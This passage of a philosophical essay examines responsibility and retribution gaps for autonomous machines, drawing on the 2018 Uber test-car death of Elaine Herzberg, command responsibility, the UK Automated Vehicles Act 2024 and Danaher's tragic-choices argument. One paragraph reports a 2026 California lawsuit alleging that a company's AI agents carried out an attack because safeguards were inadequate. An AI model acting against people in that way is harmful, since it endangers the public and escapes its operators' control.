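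1. Anna intends that they walk, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends this to happen because of both their intentions, and through plans that fit together.
3. Both of them know all this, and know that the other knows it.

A self-driving car can do its job without meeting even the first condition, because it only has to aim at reaching an address, without intending that it and its passenger go there together. Köhler concludes that we should treat such machines as instruments despite their limited agency, since we already use animals as instruments. A guard dog trainer has to train the dogs well, keep them controllable and warn buyers of the risks, and a handler has to protect bystanders. If either fails in these duties and the dog bites someone, whoever failed is to blame.

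The comparison fits the Tempe crash well. Uber was like a trainer who takes a half-trained dog into a public street, gives it to a single handler and rarely checks whether the handler is holding the lead. Vasquez was like a handler who let go of the lead. Both were at fault, whether or not a car can have intentions.

Köhler also has an answer for machines whose behaviour nobody can foresee. Sending an armed robot into battle is reckless if its actions are impossible to predict. If the machine is reliable but carries a small remaining risk, the people who use it are often responsible for the harm, depending on how large the risk was and how bad the outcome was. Where the risk was low and everyone took due care, the harm was an accident, and it is right to think nobody is responsible. This is a good reply to Matthias, who thought that such cases left a hole in our moral practices. But it does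 not remove the retribution gap, because Danaher's argument is about what happens if a bereaved family does not accept that the death was an accident.

Another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, denies that technology creates any responsibility gap. He thinks our ways of holding each other responsible are flexible and go well beyond punishment. We can demand an explanation from someone, for example, without claiming that they deserve to suffer. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, use his work to explain why the debate has made so little progress. They think it repeats a dispute that goes back to a 1962 paper by P. F. Strawson. Some philosophers hold that people are responsible because they have certain capacities, such as control over what they do, and that we should blame only people who have them. Others, following Strawson, hold that our practices of resentment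 and blame determine what it is to be responsible.

Oimann and Tollon put Danaher in the first group, because he asks whether an agent had the right capacities and used them, and Tigard in the second. This explains why Danaher and Tigard would disagree about a case even if they agreed on every fact in the crash report. The distinction helps less with Vasquez, because both groups can hold her responsible. She had the capacity to look up, and people did blame her.

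### Making managers answer in advance

Lawmakers could decide beforehand who will take the blame when no individual at a company did enough to deserve it. Danaher takes this proposal, called command responsibility, from Hellström's work on military robots. Senior managers would answer for what their company's robots do, just as officers can be answerable for crimes their troops commit. Managers who knew this would have a reason to test more carefully and to build in ways of shutting a robot down. Danaher thinks they would also be more appropriate targets for blame, since they would have had fair warning.

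Danaher has three worries about using command responsibility to blame managers. A strict version can lead to unfair verdicts, as many people think it did for Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general in the Second World War. He was executed for war crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what they were doing. Later versions of the doctrine have been more lenient, but a lenient rule might excuse the managers and bring back the retribution gap. Danaher also fears that a high standard would slow the development of robots that could save lives. Finally, some makers have no managers to hold responsible, because loose networks of people in different countries can now build robots without a clear hierarchy.

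Only some of this applies to Uber, which had a hierarchy and could have tested its cars more slowly without much loss to anyone. The Yamashita problem is harder to avoid. Warning managers in advance makes it fair to impose a duty on them, but it doesn't make them reckless if they have done everything the duty requires. De Jong notes that Volvo, Google and Mercedes have promised to accept full responsibility for crashes that their self-driving cars cause. Such a promise can settle who pays compensation, but it doesn't make anyone deserve punishment.

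The UK has chosen a narrower rule in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages. A company must take responsibility for each vehicle that the government authorises to drive itself. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If the car breaks traffic rules, the company can face fines and orders to put things right. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false or misleading safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Individual managers can be guilty too. The Act also makes it an offence to use a vehicle with neither a driver nor a licensed operator overseeing it, and for a business to use marketing that could mislead people about whether a car can drive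 itself.

None of these offences makes a manager guilty simply because a car has killed someone, so they do not impose command responsibility in the sense that worries Danaher. But the Act can therefore leave a retribution gap. If an honest company's authorised car kills a pedestrian, the person in the driver's seat is immune, and the managers have committed none of these offences. The immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because it does not cover prototypes that need a safety driver.

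### What the makers could foresee

The case for the makers' innocence depends on what they could reasonably have expected, which depends on how precisely we describe the harm. Nobody at Uber could have known that a woman with a bicycle would cross Mill Avenue at 9:58 that night, but they could easily have foreseen that somebody would cross a city street away from a crosswalk. The central reservation had brickwork that looked like a path, alongside signs telling people not to cross. Three months after the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch of road in a day, though a nearby concert may have raised the number.

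Uber's safety record is a partial defence. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. This history did not suggest that a car was about to kill a pedestrian, but it is little evidence of what would happen when the software failed and the driver was not looking, which was the risk Uber took when it removed the second person. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's ability to fix the fault afterwards does not show that it was reckless to have missed it.

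Foreseeability is also at issue in a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that an attack by the company's AI agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). An allegation in a civil suit is not a finding of guilt, and a company can be liable for a harm it should have foreseen even if nobody there was reckless.

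## Attacks on driverless cars: what to do with the urge to punish

At the end of 2018, nine months after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the New York Times reported that people in a city near Phoenix, Arizona, were attacking self-driving vans. They threw rocks, slashed tyres, and pulled in front of the vans and braked hard. The vans belonged to Waymo, which had nothing to do with Herzberg's death. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld describes the attacks as apparent retaliation for it.

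If the attacks were retaliation, they hit the wrong targets. The vans belonged to a different company from the car that killed Herzberg, were a different model, and had other people on board. Kraaijeveld concludes that nobody they attacked was to blame for her death. He admits that we cannot be certain what drove the attackers, but finds the case "suggestive".

The mismatch also counts against his reading. Someone who wanted Uber punished had little reason to slash Waymo's tyres, whereas someone who feared self-driving cars, or resented companies testing them on local streets, might attack any of them, perhaps just to get them out of town. Angry people sometimes lash out at whatever is nearest, so retribution remains possible, but people attack driverless cars for other reasons too. In June 2025, people in Los Angeles set several Waymo cars on fire during protests against immigration raids.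 One explanation at the time was that the cars film the street and the police can ask for the footage.

### What an unsatisfied desire could do

Danaher describes three possible consequences of a retribution gap. The first is moral scapegoating. If the Arizona attackers were avenging Herzberg, Waymo and its backup drivers were scapegoats.

Kneer and Christen distinguish mistaken blame from blame that someone has deliberately steered. People may mistakenly condemn a programmer who took every precaution, or blame the machine and let off a careless programmer. A manufacturer might deliberately steer blame by encouraging the public to see its robot as the culprit. Kneer and Christen point out that this should worry even philosophers who think some human is always responsible, because that human might escape blame.

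When a careless programmer escapes in this way, there is no retribution gap, since somebody does deserve punishment. But outsiders may find it hard to tell such a case from a real gap, because a careless company has every reason to say, as an innocent one would, that nobody could have foreseen what its machine did.

The second consequence is a loss of trust in the law. Danaher cites the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban, who argue, in his summary, that most people have fairly fixed intuitions about which acts are wrong and how the law should punish them, including a preference for retribution. If the courts depart too far from them, people stop trusting the courts and may turn to vigilantism. Suppose a robot kills someone and a court correctly finds that no human was culpable. The victim's neighbours may feel that the court has let somebody get away with it,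 and go looking for that person themselves.

Robinson and Kurzban's critics, the legal scholars Braman, Kahan and Hoffman, call this view "punishment naturalism". In their own view, "punishment realism", people in a particular community may agree about punishment, but the agreement comes from the community's culture and can change. The evidence on how people blame robots does not settle the dispute. Kneer and Christen found broadly similar patterns of blame in the US, Japan and Germany, which is what Robinson and Kurzban would expect. But all three are rich, industrialised democracies, and Kneer and Christen cite research showing that moral judgements differ considerably across a wider range of cultures.

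The third consequence, if the critics are right, is that robots might help change how people think about punishment. Danaher thinks that a growing number of harms with nobody to punish could unsettle the retributivism that prevails in many countries. This would give people who want criminal justice to focus on reducing harm what he calls a "strategic opening".

The second and third consequences are in tension, because the more fixed people's intuitions are, the greater the danger to the law and the smaller the chance of reform. Both could still happen if people distrusted the courts for a generation and then changed their minds. Danaher does not say which he expects.

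Kneer and Christen worry that people might adapt too well to retribution gaps and no longer want to punish anyone when a robot is involved, even someone who deserves it. People who had learned to treat every robot crash as nobody's fault might not have cared that Vasquez was looking down, or asked what Uber's managers knew about it.

### Kraaijeveld's debunking argument

Danaher mostly asks what the urge to punish will do to society. Kraaijeveld asks whether we should trust it. He uses a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. The philosopher Joshua Greene had already tried to debunk retributive intuitions on the grounds that they come from emotional "alarm-bell" processes in the brain. Kraaijeveld prefers a later version by Isaac Wiegman, which depends on what anger evolved to do. It runs roughly as follows:

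1. Anger makes people feel that punishing a wrongdoer is worth doing in itself, whatever the consequences.
2. People evolved to feel this way because punishing wrongdoers had useful consequences, such as deterring them.
3. So they would feel this way even if punishment had no value apart from its consequences.
4. The feeling is therefore no evidence that punishment has such value.

Kraaijeveld's conclusion leaves open that retribution might be justified. He denies only that anyone can justify it by appealing to the intuition that wrongdoers should suffer. Similarly, if a car's fuel gauge sticks at "full", the tank may still be full, but the driver can't tell from the gauge. Retributivists who have other arguments can keep them, and Kraaijeveld does not examine whether the philosophers Danaher cites have any.

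The argument may undermine too much. Animals that hated pain were more likely to avoid injury and survive, so by the same reasoning, our feeling that pain is bad in itself would be no evidence that it is. But people who want to replace retribution with a system that reduces suffering usually rely on that feeling. Kraaijeveld would have to explain why the argument works against anger but not against the feeling that pain is bad.

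Even if the argument is sound, it is least useful in the cases Kraaijeveld is writing about. Retributivists already believe that nobody should suffer a punishment they do not deserve, so they would condemn the Arizona attacks without the evolutionary argument. Kraaijeveld makes a similar point when he says that where there is no culprit, the idea of retribution points "toward nothing". The debunking argument matters more when there is a culprit. If it works, people's anger at Vasquez was no evidence that she deserved to suffer for its own sake, and a judge would need some other reason to punish her.

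### Training the urge

Kraaijeveld doesn't think people can simply decide to stop feeling retributive. He compares the urge to an implicit bias, an automatic association that can make people discriminate without meaning to. The philosophers Jules Holroyd and Daniel Kelly argue that we are responsible for such biases because we can control them indirectly, by changing our habits or surroundings. One method is to rehearse an if-then plan until it becomes automatic. In their example, a person practises thinking "safe" whenever they see a Black face.

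Kraaijeveld proposes a similar plan for harm caused by robots: "If I learn of robot harm but cannot identify a target for blame", then I will think that retribution is not the right response. In a footnote he adds an earlier step, in which the person tries to find someone to blame. Without this step, the plan could produce the overreaction that Kneer and Christen fear, because people would learn to drop the question of blame as soon as they heard that a robot was involved.

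The first half of the plan is weak because it applies only when people can't find a culprit, and someone who is scapegoating believes they have found one. If the Arizona attackers blamed Waymo for Herzberg's death, the plan would not have applied to them. They needed to know more about who had caused the crash. Kraaijeveld also offers no experiment showing that if-then plans reduce the wish to punish. Such plans may suit a newspaper reader who wants to be fair better than a bereaved parent, who has little reason to try them.

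Kraaijeveld's argument does not by itself remove the retribution gap, although he writes that once we understand retributive intuitions properly, "there may be no retribution gap to speak of". Danaher's argument depends only on people having the desire for retribution, whether or not it is justified. Kraaijeveld accepts that, whatever philosophers think about punishment, people may want retribution, find nobody to blame and remain unsatisfied, which is the gap Danaher describes. Kraaijeveld does give people a reason not to act on the desire, and if his training worked on enough of them, the gap would eventually shrink.

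Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, raises a similar doubt, although she also thinks people should resist the retributive urge. Danaher worries that the public will lose trust in the law, and Gogoshin finds it unclear whether Kraaijeveld addresses this worry. She prefers a reply by the philosopher Peter Königs, who points out that the law can impose sanctions for forward-looking reasons, such as preventing future accidents. Königs thinks such sanctions could satisfy the public's desire for justice.

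An advantage of Königs's reply is that a court or regulator can act on it without changing anyone's character. Either could, for example, order a company to take its cars off the road until it had fixed a fault, whether or not anyone at the company deserved punishment. But the reply depends on what people will accept. The experiments Danaher cites suggest that people are reluctant to support a system without retribution, so some would probably still be angry.

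### Welcoming some gaps

Danaher later became more positive about responsibility gaps, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should sometimes welcome them because they can spare people the burden of a tragic choice. In such a choice, no decision can reconcile the competing moral obligations or values, so the person choosing has to sacrifice one of them.

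His main example is a doctor with two patients, aged 80 and 50, who has the time and resources to save only one. Doctors faced choices like this when allocating ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The doctor might save the younger patient because that patient can expect more years of healthy life. Danaher, following the philosopher Bernard Williams, thinks that this choice does not cancel her obligation to the older patient. Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts of desire. A doctor may go on feeling that she failed the patient she let die, just as someone who chooses between two holidays may go on wanting the one they gave up.

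Danaher describes three ways to cope. The doctor can deceive herself into thinking the choice wasn't tragic. She can make the choice and live with it, but then she may suffer guilt and unfair blame. Or she can pass the decision to someone else, who then bears the burden. Danaher compares this last option with the work of Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that users don't have to.

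A machine could make the decision without suffering, so Danaher thinks machines offer a less harmful form of delegation, at least while they have no inner life to damage. But this helps the doctor only if everyone, including the hospital and the public, accepts that she was not responsible for the choice. Danaher therefore wants us to leave this gap open rather than look for a human to blame.

One obvious reply is that somebody chose to use the machine, and the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision remain just as responsible for the result. Danaher answers with an example of two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field. They can be right to take the dispute to an arbitrator, but the arbitrator's decision is still not theirs. He adds that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, even when no machine is involved.

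This second answer is more important, but it makes the machine look less necessary, because if the doctor did nothing wrong, we could stop blaming her without one. Danaher responds that our habits of guilt and blame are hard to break and that machines might help us break them. The evidence for this psychological prediction is not encouraging, since Kneer and Christen's participants blamed a general more when he sent an AI pilot.

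Danaher acknowledges that people who keep handing over hard decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them. He also acknowledges that companies may pretend a choice was tragic to avoid responsibility for it. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) give some reason to fear this in *Hiding Behind Machines*, where they warn that people may hand over morally sensitive choices more readily if delegating to a machine relieves them of more guilt than delegating to a person.

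Danaher's safeguard is to discuss openly, before anyone hands over the decision, whether the choice is really tragic and whether a machine should make it. A social insurance fund could compensate people if things went badly wrong. But he also says that an opaque machine is sometimes better than a transparent one, because nobody has to spell out which patients lose. This makes the safeguard harder to apply, because a hospital that had cut corners would also prefer a machine that nobody could inspect, and patients would have trouble telling it from a hospital facing a truly tragic choice.

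Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) agree that some gaps are welcome but criticise Danaher's reason as too narrow. They imagine two racist employees, Smith and Jones, who reject job applications from Black people. Smith enjoys it and Jones does it out of habit. Neither faces a tragic choice or feels any burden, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to replace them with a machine. Munch and colleagues think there is a reason besides the benefit to the applicants, because being responsible for wrongdoing makes people's lives worse, even if they never feel guilty and nobody finds out.

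This extends the argument well beyond Danaher's dilemmas, but the reason it adds seems weak. Suppose the machine rejected the same applicants as Smith and Jones. The two men's lives might go slightly better, but the applicants would be treated just as badly and would have nobody to hold to account. Munch and colleagues claim only that there is some reason in favour of a gap, which other considerations can outweigh, and in this case those considerations surely would. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed Danaher's paper warmly for the online journal Jotwell, likewise expects to keep arguing for closing such gaps in most of her own work.

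The 2022 paper departs less from the 2016 one than its title suggests. Danaher had never objected to autonomous robots, and he had already seen the retribution gap as an opportunity for people who reject retributivism. He still worries about scapegoating, which is one of his reasons for not rushing to find a responsible human. But he now recommends leaving some gaps open and is mainly concerned with whether people should have to take responsibility for a choice before they make it. His argument covers only tragic choices. Nobody had to choose between two lives when the Uber car approached Herzberg, so the argument gives no reason to welcome a gap there.

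It also does not remove the problem Danaher described in 2016. The family of the patient who died may not care that the choice was tragic. If they want someone punished, the doctor who switched on the machine is the nearest person to blame.
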